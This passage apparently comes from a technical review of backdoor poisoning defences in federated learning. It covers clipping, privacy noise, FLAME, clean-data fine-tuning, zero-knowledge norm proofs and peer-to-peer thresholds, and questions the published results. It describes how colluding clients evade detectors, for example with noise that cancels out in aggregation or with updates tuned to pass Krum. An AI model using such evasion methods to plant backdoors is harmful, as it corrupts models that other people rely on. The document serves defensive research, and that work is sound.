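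In its theorem, FLAME calls a model with enough differential privacy "backdoor-free". Differential privacy supports a weaker claim, because it only limits the change in probabilities to a factor of e^ε, which grows quickly when attackers collude. FLAME supports the theorem with an analysis of linear models and relies on experiments for neural networks.

One of those experiments used traffic from household devices, with 40 malicious clients among 100. Noise of 0.01 without any other defence left the backdoor's success rate at 100%. Noise of 0.08 cut the rate to 3.5%, but main-task accuracy fell from 100% to 66.7%. When the server first filtered out suspicious updates and clipped the rest, the success rate with noise of 0.01 was 0%, with no loss of accuracy. Filtering with the same noise but no clipping also gave 0%, so the filter may have removed the malicious updates by itself.

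A test in which the filter failed is more informative. Eighty of 200 clients were malicious, and they poisoned different shares of their data so that their updates blended in with honest ones. With filtering alone, the backdoor succeeded every time. The complete defence, which adds clipping and noise, reduced its success rate to 0%, but the test did not measure the effects of the two separately.

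In tests by Qin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, one malicious client among 100 used an optimised trigger to reach an attack success rate of 100% against a defence based on differential privacy and 99.12% against FLAME. The privacy-based defence held ten Neurotoxin clients to 1.67%, but clipping at 1.0 without noise did almost as well. Neither clipping nor noise can remove the part of an optimised trigger's effect that doesn't depend on a poisoned update.

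### Separating noise from tighter clipping

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, tested several combinations of clipping and noise on a model that detects cyberattacks. They simulated ten oilfield sites that train the model together for 30 rounds. Two sites taught it to classify attack traffic as normal whenever the traffic carried a trigger. Two servers used a reference update they had trained on a small clean dataset to jointly check the length and direction of each site's update without seeing it in full.

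The checks did not stop the backdoor, because its updates were short and pointed in nearly the same direction as the reference. The servers then tried three further steps:

- They clipped each accepted update to the length of the reference update.
- They added Gaussian noise to the average, with a multiplier z that set its strength.
- They limited each coordinate of the noisy average, using the matching coordinate of the reference. Aljumaily and colleagues call this the aggregate clip.

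The table shows results over ten random seeds. Clean F1 measures accuracy without an attack, weighting every traffic class equally, and the best score is 1. The privacy budgets account for the noise but not for what the servers reveal about which updates they accepted.

| Defence | Backdoor success rate | Clean F1 | Privacy budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 1.000 | 0.708 | None |
| Clipping | 0.993 | 0.697 | None |
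| Clipping and noise, z = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.696 | 113 |
| Clipping, noise and aggregate clip, z = 0.5 | 0.411 | 0.689 | 113 |
| Clipping, noise and aggregate clip, z = 1 | 0.150 | 0.680 | 41 |
| Clipping, noise and aggregate clip, z = 2 | 0.091 | 0.615 | 17 |

Aljumaily and colleagues write that neither clipping nor noise had any effect alone. Their table supports this for clipping, but it has no result for noise without clipping. It shows only that adding noise at z = 0.5 on top of clipping made almost no difference.

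The signal-to-noise calculation leads to a similar conclusion. If both malicious updates reach the clipping limit C and all ten sites pass the checks, the attackers move the model by 0.2C per round. At z = 0.5, the noise has standard deviation 0.05C along any one direction, so the ratio is 4 in the first round. If the model forgot none of the backdoor between rounds, the ratio would reach about 22 by round 30. The full noise vector is about 2.4C long, longer than any clipped update, but it leaves the backdoor intact because it is spread across all 2,319 parameters.

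Adding the aggregate clip gave the largest improvement, cutting the backdoor's success rate from 0.992 to 0.411 at the same noise level. The clip may have worked because the trigger used the three input features that ranked lowest for the main task. The clean reference would hardly change the weights for those features, so the clip would allow only small changes there. The experiment did not test the aggregate clip without noise, so the clip alone could have produced much of this improvement. The later rows are better evidence that noise helps. With the aggregate clip in place, raising z from 0.5 to 1 reduced the success rate from 0.411 to 0.150 and lowered F1 by 0.009.

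Further noise helped less. Going from z = 1 to z = 2 reduced the backdoor's success rate by another 0.059 but lowered F1 by 0.065. At z = 1, the network still classified about one triggered attack in seven as normal. The trimmed mean did better without any noise, with a success rate of 0.054 and an F1 of 0.690, but it requires access to the individual updates.

Clipping worked much better against a boosted version of the backdoor, with its updates multiplied by three. The success rate was 0.872 with the checks alone and 0.048 once the servers added clipping. Aljumaily and colleagues report that the boosted backdoor passed the first check, which allowed updates up to 3.5 times as long as the reference, and that clipping then removed it. It is unclear why it did so much worse under clipping than the unboosted backdoor, since clipping should leave boosted updates at least as long as unboosted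 ones. The result shows that clipping can help against careless boosting, but an attacker who respects the bound would send the unboosted version.

The large privacy budgets fit the earlier arithmetic. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated ε from a formula that, at its minimum, gives

ε = T/(2z²) + √(2T · ln(1/δ))/z

With T = 30 rounds and δ = 0.00001, reaching ε = 1 would require z of about 27, more than 13 times the noise that had already reduced F1 to 0.615. At ε = 17, the guarantee allows one client to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to 24 million. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore describe the noise as a heuristic defence and do not claim that it provides meaningful privacy.

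### How can client-added noise hide an attack?

Averaging reduces noise that clients add independently. To leave noise of σ = 0.025 in an average of 30 updates, each client has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. In a network with 44,426 weights, the noise added to each update has a norm of about 29. An update whose norm was at most 3 before the noise was added is almost invisible to a detector, whether it is honest or malicious.

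The same noise makes a norm limit harder to enforce. A server that clipped these noisy updates to length 3 would shrink everything in them by about nine tenths, including what honest clients had learned. Clients would have to clip before adding the noise, and the server could no longer tell from the updates it received whether they had.

Li and colleagues tested how client-added noise affects six defences that judge updates or models individually. Honest clients clipped the gradient of each training example and added noise during local training. This clipping limits the effect of one example, whereas the threshold M limits a whole update. In each round, 30 of 120 clients took part, and by default six of those 30 were malicious.

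Malicious clients who followed the privacy rules produced weaker backdoors. On handwritten digits, with two attackers, ε = 5 and no other defence, their backdoor success rate was 40.89%, compared with 88.91% for attackers who skipped the rules. But following the rules also made them hard to detect. Malicious updates closely resembled one another until noise brought the similarity between almost any two updates close to zero, and the defences then removed honest and malicious updates alike.

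Li and colleagues then built RING, an attack in which malicious clients coordinate their noise. The noise looks like ordinary privacy noise when the server examines one update, but it cancels out when the server adds the updates together. The table compares the three kinds of attacker on handwritten digits, with six attackers per round and ε = 5.

| Defence | Attackers add ordinary noise | Attackers skip the privacy steps | Attackers' noise cancels |
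|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.56% | 99.95% | 99.98% |
| DeepSight | 95.61% | 10.66% | 99.99% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.49% | 99.99% | 100% |
| FLAME | 69.25% | 11.36% | 99.99% |
| MESAS | 79.60% | 99.80% | 98.12% |
| FreqFed | 12.12% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82.19% | 91.89% | 99.96% |

Across four datasets and all six defences, the cancelling attack had an average success rate of 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary noise and 51.9% for attackers who skipped the privacy steps. Some of the models included in the average were weak at their main task. On the tweet dataset, which has only two classes, main-task accuracy was mostly between 55% and 65%, not far above guessing, so high attack success matters less there than on the digits, where accuracy was around 90%.

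Cancellation removes only the attackers' own noise from the average, so with two attackers among 30 clients, the total noise falls by about 3%. Yet without any other defence, two attackers reached 86.92% with cancelling noise, compared with 40.89% when they followed the rules. The small drop in total noise can hardly explain such a large difference. Ordinary privacy noise may also keep a malicious client from learning the backdoor well.

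### When the disguise fails

The cancelling attack needs at least two colluding clients in the same round. A pair was often detected because its two noise vectors were exact opposites. MESAS limited a pair's success to 3.88% on the digits, and FLAME limited it to 24.86% on the tweets. With four attackers, success rose above 90% in both cases.

The attackers also need honest clients to add enough noise to hide the malicious updates. When Li and colleagues reduced the noise on the digits by raising ε to 10, the attack's success rate fell to between 10% and 15% under Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed, but stayed above 99% under the other three defences. A server could therefore expose some attackers by asking for less noise, but honest clients would lose privacy.

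Random selection makes the attack harder in large networks. If attackers control 1% of a large population and the server draws 30 clients, two or more attackers are selected together in about 3.6% of rounds. At 0.1%, this happens about once in 2,300 rounds. Li and colleagues selected clients in a fixed order in most of their experiments. When they switched to random selection with 20% of clients malicious, the attack's success rate still exceeded 97%. With 5% malicious, the success rate was lower and varied more between defences.

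Li and colleagues considered several countermeasures, and each had a cost:

- The server can discard a random share of the updates to disturb the cancellation. This lowered main-task accuracy more noticeably than it lowered the attack's success.
- It can set a strict deadline, since attackers need time to coordinate. This assumes that honest clients have similar devices and connections, and it would exclude slower ones.
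- It can add noise of its own after averaging. In a test on the digits, strong server noise reduced the attack's success from 99.91% to 42.45%, but accuracy fell from 88.24% to 11.18%, close to guessing.

Honest clients in that last test had already added noise, so the result does not show that server noise always ruins a model. If only the server adds noise, malicious clients have no noise from honest clients to imitate, and a detector can examine the updates before the server adds noise.

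Secure aggregation removes that opportunity. The six defences cannot run under it, so attackers do not need to disguise anything. Li and colleagues expect an attack in that setting to do about as well as in ordinary private training.

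## What has to be added to a norm bound?

Clipping limits how much each malicious client can add to the global model, but it does not remove a backdoor that the model has already learned. Fenaux and colleagues' attacker got past plain clipping with one malicious client in 20. They therefore propose Hammer and Anvil, in which the server clips or filters updates during training and then retrains the finished model on clean data.

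### Why two defences might cover each other's gaps

The argument uses a quantity δ, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

δ = ‖E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update]‖

Clipping and outlier detection should work better when δ is large, because honest clients are the majority and malicious updates far from theirs stand out. Fenaux and colleagues infer that above some value δ₁, this kind of defence stops every backdoor.

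Fine-tuning on clean data should work better when δ is small, because the malicious updates then change the model only slightly and fine-tuning brings it close to a model trained on clean data alone. This suggests a second value, δ₂, below which fine-tuning removes every backdoor.

Suppose δ₁ is 5 and δ₂ is 2. Filtering updates alone leaves a server open to attacks with δ up to 5, and fine-tuning alone leaves it open to attacks with δ above 2. A server that does both is open only to attacks with δ between 2 and 5. If better fine-tuning raised δ₂ to 6, the two protected ranges would overlap and no attack would succeed.

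The claims about large and small δ rest on informal arguments. The claim that the two ranges can overlap is a conjecture, which experiments can support but not prove. It is trivially true if accuracy doesn't matter, because a server can destroy any backdoor by replacing the model with random numbers, as the paper points out. The conjecture is only interesting if the model remains accurate where the ranges overlap.

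The argument for large δ applies better to outlier detection than to clipping. Krum can discard an update that is far from the others, but clipping shortens every update over the threshold to the same length, so it does not become more effective as δ grows.

δ also leaves out how many attackers there are and how many rounds they take part in. Eight attackers can have the same δ as one and still move the model eight times as far. Small changes can also add up over many rounds, whereas the server fine-tunes only once, at the end.

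### Clipped super-fine-tuning

The fine-tuning method adapts super-fine-tuning, a 2022 technique for centrally trained models. Super-fine-tuning repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. The high rates are meant to push the model away from the backdoored weights, and the low rates let it recover its accuracy.

The original method destroyed the accuracy of federated models without removing the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues fixed this by clipping the gradient, the vector that determines each training step. The server does this clipping, which is separate from clipping client updates. They fine-tuned for 100 passes over the 2,000 withheld CIFAR-10 images, 4% of the training data.

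Clipped super-fine-tuning did not reliably remove backdoors on its own. With one malicious client in 20, a gradient threshold of 2 and no other defence, a stamped trigger still worked on 87.47% of pictures afterwards, although a blended trigger's success rate fell to 17.51%. The 87.47% partly reflects the choice of threshold, because thresholds of 5 and 10 removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy in a separate test with one malicious client. With eight malicious clients, none of the tested thresholds was enough.

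A server can't measure the success rate of a backdoor it doesn't know about, so it needs another sign that fine-tuning has run long enough. After training with Krum, accuracy and backdoor success both levelled off at about the 20th pass. The server could therefore stop fine-tuning when accuracy levels off.

### Results of the combined defences

Fenaux and colleagues paired clipped super-fine-tuning with norm clipping, Krum and median of means. Median of means averages client updates in random groups, then takes the median of the group averages for each parameter. The attacker adapted to whichever defence the server used during training. Against Krum, for example, the attacker mixed the malicious update with the honest average until Krum selected the mixture. In a run with one malicious client, Krum selected the mixture in every round, even though the malicious update made up 40% to 60% of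 it.

The table shows backdoor success after fine-tuning on 2,000 pictures, averaged over three runs. The first figure in each cell is for the stamped trigger and the second for the blended one.

| Defence during training | 1 malicious of 20 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.47% / 17.51% | 93.68% / 98.88% | 91.51% / 66.68% | 98.70% / 99.92% | 78–82% |
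| Norm clipping | 17.33% / 13.06% | 40.33% / 41.82% | 67.86% / 68.10% | 83.99% / 93.70% | 84% |
| Median of means | 4.83% / 2.02% | 84.73% / 7.13% | 96.69% / 99.47% | 90.83% / 99.96% | 78–82% |
| Krum | 11.74% / 4.94% | 10.91% / 9.44% | 19.11% / 7.91% | 36.28% / 9.22% | 70–76% |

Adding fine-tuning to norm clipping reduced the stamped trigger's success from 90.49% to 17.33% against one attacker. Against two attackers, the backdoor still worked on about 40% of pictures, and against four it worked on most of them. The attackers scaled their updates to the same kind of limit in every case, so the backdoor's higher success probably comes from the number of attackers, which δ does not measure.

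Krum with fine-tuning (Krum⁺) was the only combination that kept every backdoor success rate below 50%, the level at which Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as successful. That standard is lenient, since a backdoor with a 36.28% success rate still works on more than a third of targeted pictures.

The paper reports that fine-tuning after Krum (Krum⁺) lowers accuracy by at most 4.05 percentage points. But that is relative to Krum alone, which is already inaccurate because it uses only one update per round. The Krum⁺ models were 8 to 14 points less accurate than models trained with norm clipping and then fine-tuned.

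With only 500 clean pictures, accuracy fell further. Krum⁺ still kept all eight results below 50%, but its accuracy fell to between 57% and 64%. For norm clipping, six of eight results were below 50% instead of four, while accuracy fell from about 84% to between 68% and 76%. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits a small clean set and so overwrites more of what it had learned, including the backdoor. They also used looser gradient thresholds with the smaller set, which could have had the same effect.

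### Do the results fit the theory?

Tests with earlier attacks fit the theory poorly. The paper describes model replacement as an attack with large updates and Neurotoxin as one with small updates. Krum should therefore stop model replacement, and fine-tuning should remove Neurotoxin's backdoor. With a stamped trigger, the reverse happened:

| Attack | Krum alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
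| Model replacement, large updates | 100.00% | 6.29% | 14.34% |
| Neurotoxin, small updates | 4.17% | 99.04% | 4.22% |

The labels "large" and "small" may not describe δ accurately in these runs. Model replacement also reduced accuracy under Krum to 10%, no better than guessing, so a server would have noticed the attack before fine-tuning restored accuracy to 73.38%. Each defence worked where the other failed, which supports using both, but the results are not good evidence that update size determines which defence works.

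*FLAME* also combines several defences: a filter, clipping and noise. Against the same kind of attacker, the backdoor success rate was 55.61% with two malicious clients among 20 and 98.25% with eight. Fenaux and colleagues argue that this combination is vulnerable to short updates from many attackers. Their argument explains the result with eight attackers better than the one with two, though 55.61% is only just above the rate they count as a successful attack. By their reasoning, *FLAME* lacks a step that removes a backdoor from the finished model.

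### How far might the results carry over?

All 20 clients took part in every round. In a phone network, attackers would usually take part less often, so fine-tuning might have less to remove. The attacker also saw the honest updates in advance, which helps greatly against Krum but is unrealistic in most deployments.

The main results are for CIFAR-10 with the data divided evenly. Krum⁺ also kept backdoor success below 50% when clients held uneven shares of each class. It did the same on MNIST digits, where backdoor success after fine-tuning ranged from 8.63% to 23.91%. But on MNIST, a model trained only on the server's 2,400 clean images reached 94.67% accuracy, compared with at least 97.39% for Krum⁺. A server that does this well with its own data has less need for federated learning, so MNIST is an easy test.

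The clean set may be harder to obtain in practice. A company that uses federated learning to avoid collecting private messages may have no representative sample of them. All these tests also used artificial triggers, whereas edge-case backdoors use rare natural inputs. A small clean set will contain few such inputs, so fine-tuning might leave the backdoor in place or erase what the model had learned from honest clients about similar inputs.

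The team that designed the combination also ran the attacks on it. Fenaux and colleagues argue that their attacker is adapted to both stages because it sends the largest update that passes the first defence, which leaves the most for fine-tuning to remove. An attacker could instead train a backdoor specifically to survive fine-tuning. They tried one such backdoor, Forget-Me-Not, with eight malicious clients and no defence during training, and fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 95.5% to 35.70%. With the same number of malicious clients, the ordinary stamped trigger still succeeded 98.70% of the time after fine-tuning, so Forget-Me-Not was a weak test of the second stage. A stronger test might simulate the server's fine-tuning while computing each malicious update, much as Anticipate simulates later rounds of honest training.

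### Enforcing a limit on hidden updates

To enforce a norm limit under secure aggregation, *RoFL*, the system built by Lycklama and colleagues, makes each client prove that its update is short enough. The client uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. In outline, a round works like this:

1. The client rounds each parameter's change to a small integer w, typically of 8 or 16 bits.
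2. For each w, the client sends a commitment, the pair g^w · h^r and g^r. Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group, and r is the random mask from secure aggregation. The commitment hides w but prevents the client from changing it later.
3. The client attaches a range proof that every w lies within a permitted range.
4. For a limit on the Euclidean norm, the client also commits to each w², proves that it is the square of the committed w, and proves that the squares add up to less than M².
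5. The server checks the proofs and multiplies the clients' commitments together. Multiplication adds the exponents, so commitments to 5 and 7 give a commitment to 12. The server then removes the combined mask and recovers the sum of the updates.

In the last step, the server has to find an exponent, which is infeasible for large numbers but quick here because the sums are small. The second half of each commitment, g^r, lets the server check that the masks add up correctly. Without this check, a malicious client could corrupt the total by using inconsistent masks.

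Enforcing the Euclidean limit requires the range proof as well as the sum of squares because the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. If it wrapped at 101, changes of 10 and 1 would have squares that add up to 101, which would count as 0. An attacker could use this to pass off a long update as a short one. The range proof prevents this by limiting each w so that the sum can't wrap.

### What the proofs cost

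For an update with 262,000 parameters, creating the proofs for a limit on the Euclidean norm took 157 seconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The server took about 20 seconds to check each client's proofs. Each client sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as without encryption. The times and the amount of data grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so for a network with 11 million parameters, each client would have to send about 3 GB in every round.

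If the server limits the largest coordinate instead, it can check a random sample of parameters. The server picks the sample after clients have sent their commitments, so an attacker can't adjust the chosen values. If 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has roughly a one in 100 million chance of missing every violation. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9 and the server's from 19 seconds to 3. An attack that breaks the limit on far fewer parameters could escape detection, but in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, attacks failed when they broke the limit on 2% or fewer of the parameters.

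Sampling does not work for a Euclidean limit, because a single unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap around. Lycklama and colleagues instead shrink the update by training the model in a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions, using a projection that preserves Euclidean length. The table shows the effect for a 273,000-parameter CIFAR-10 network and 48 clients. They extrapolated the results for the two full proofs from shorter runs.

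| Method | Time per round | Data sent, relative to secure aggregation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 21 s | 1× | 86% |
| Euclidean limit, full proof | 2,250 s | 36× | 85% |
| Euclidean limit, compressed update | 208 s | 5× | 82% |
| Coordinate limit, full proof | 2,216 s | 24× | 85% |
| Coordinate limit, sampled proof | 131 s | 24× | 85% |

The proofs add proportionally less time when training is slow. On a text model with 818,000 parameters, sampled proofs increased the time per round by about 26%, from 881 to 1,114 seconds. The server can also start the next round while it checks the previous one, and reset the model if a proof fails. This made the CIFAR-10 task 39% faster.

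These figures describe one prototype, and other proof systems have different trade-offs. In a smaller test with 8,192 parameters, the Groth16 proof system cut the server's time to check a proof from 0.57 seconds to 0.01, but raised the client's time to create it from 5.5 seconds to 610.

The proofs do nothing against a backdoor trained to fit inside the limit, because such an update has a valid proof.

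### Separate limits in peer-to-peer learning

In some systems there is no central server, and each participant, or peer, keeps its own model, exchanges updates with its neighbours, and averages them with its own. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) proposes two clipping thresholds for this setting. A peer clips its neighbours' updates at norm 0.1 but its own at 1, because it can trust its own.

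In the main test of the defence, 60 peers learned to recognise handwritten digits, and each had 12 neighbours on average. The attacker controlled six peers, chosen for their central positions in the network, which poisoned half their data and boosted their updates tenfold. A single threshold of 0.25 for all updates cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40%, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Thresholds of 0.5 and 1 preserved more accuracy, but the backdoor's success rate approached 100%. With a threshold of 0.05, the model did not learn at all. With the two separate thresholds, backdoor success was 0% after 200 rounds and accuracy reached 96%.

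The difference in thresholds helps explain the result. Under a single threshold, one malicious neighbour can send an update as long as the peer's own. With thresholds of 0.1 for neighbours and 1 for the peer itself, ten malicious neighbours would have to push in the same direction to match a peer whose own update reaches its limit. The peer also learns less from honest neighbours, but this may have done little harm here because each peer already had 5,200 digit images, enough to learn much of the task alone.

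The CIFAR-10 test was easier for the defence. One of 30 peers was malicious, poisoned only 0.5% of its data and did not boost its updates. The peers did not clip updates for about the first 50 rounds, because early clipping could stop their models from converging. Clipping then contained the attack, although tighter thresholds reduced accuracy. An attacker who knew this schedule could send boosted updates before clipping began, but backdoors planted early often fade quickly, so it is unclear how much this would help. Syros and colleagues leave attacks adapted to their defence for future work.

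### Which additions work with secure aggregation?

Krum⁺ did best against the adaptive attacker, but neither Krum nor *FLAME*'s filter can run under ordinary secure aggregation, because both compare individual updates. Two servers that do not collude can make these comparisons privately, though the private version of *FLAME* took hours per round. Lycklama and colleagues report, from discussions with people in the industry, that organisations have struggled to set up servers run by independent parties.

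Median of means needs only group averages, so a server could in principle run secure aggregation separately within each group. Smaller groups would hide each client's update less well. One version repeats the procedure with new random groups to improve robustness, but this would reveal overlapping sums from which the server might work out individual updates. Median of means also failed against two malicious clients using the stamped trigger, even after fine-tuning.

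The two-threshold rule requires only a limit on each neighbour's update, which proofs like those in *RoFL* could enforce. But a peer with a dozen neighbours would have to check a dozen sets of proofs every round, and a sum over so few updates offers less privacy than a sum over hundreds.

Fine-tuning is the easiest defense to combine with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the finished model and its own clean data. A server could enforce a norm limit with proofs during training and fine-tune afterwards. In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, clipping with fine-tuning held backdoor success below 20% when one client in 20 was malicious, but not when two were.

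The server could also use the clean data to help set the clipping threshold. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that it compute an update on public data and estimate the threshold from that update's norm, as an alternative to using the median of reported norms. Attackers could not move this threshold by reporting false norms, but it would suit honest clients only if the server's data resembled theirs.
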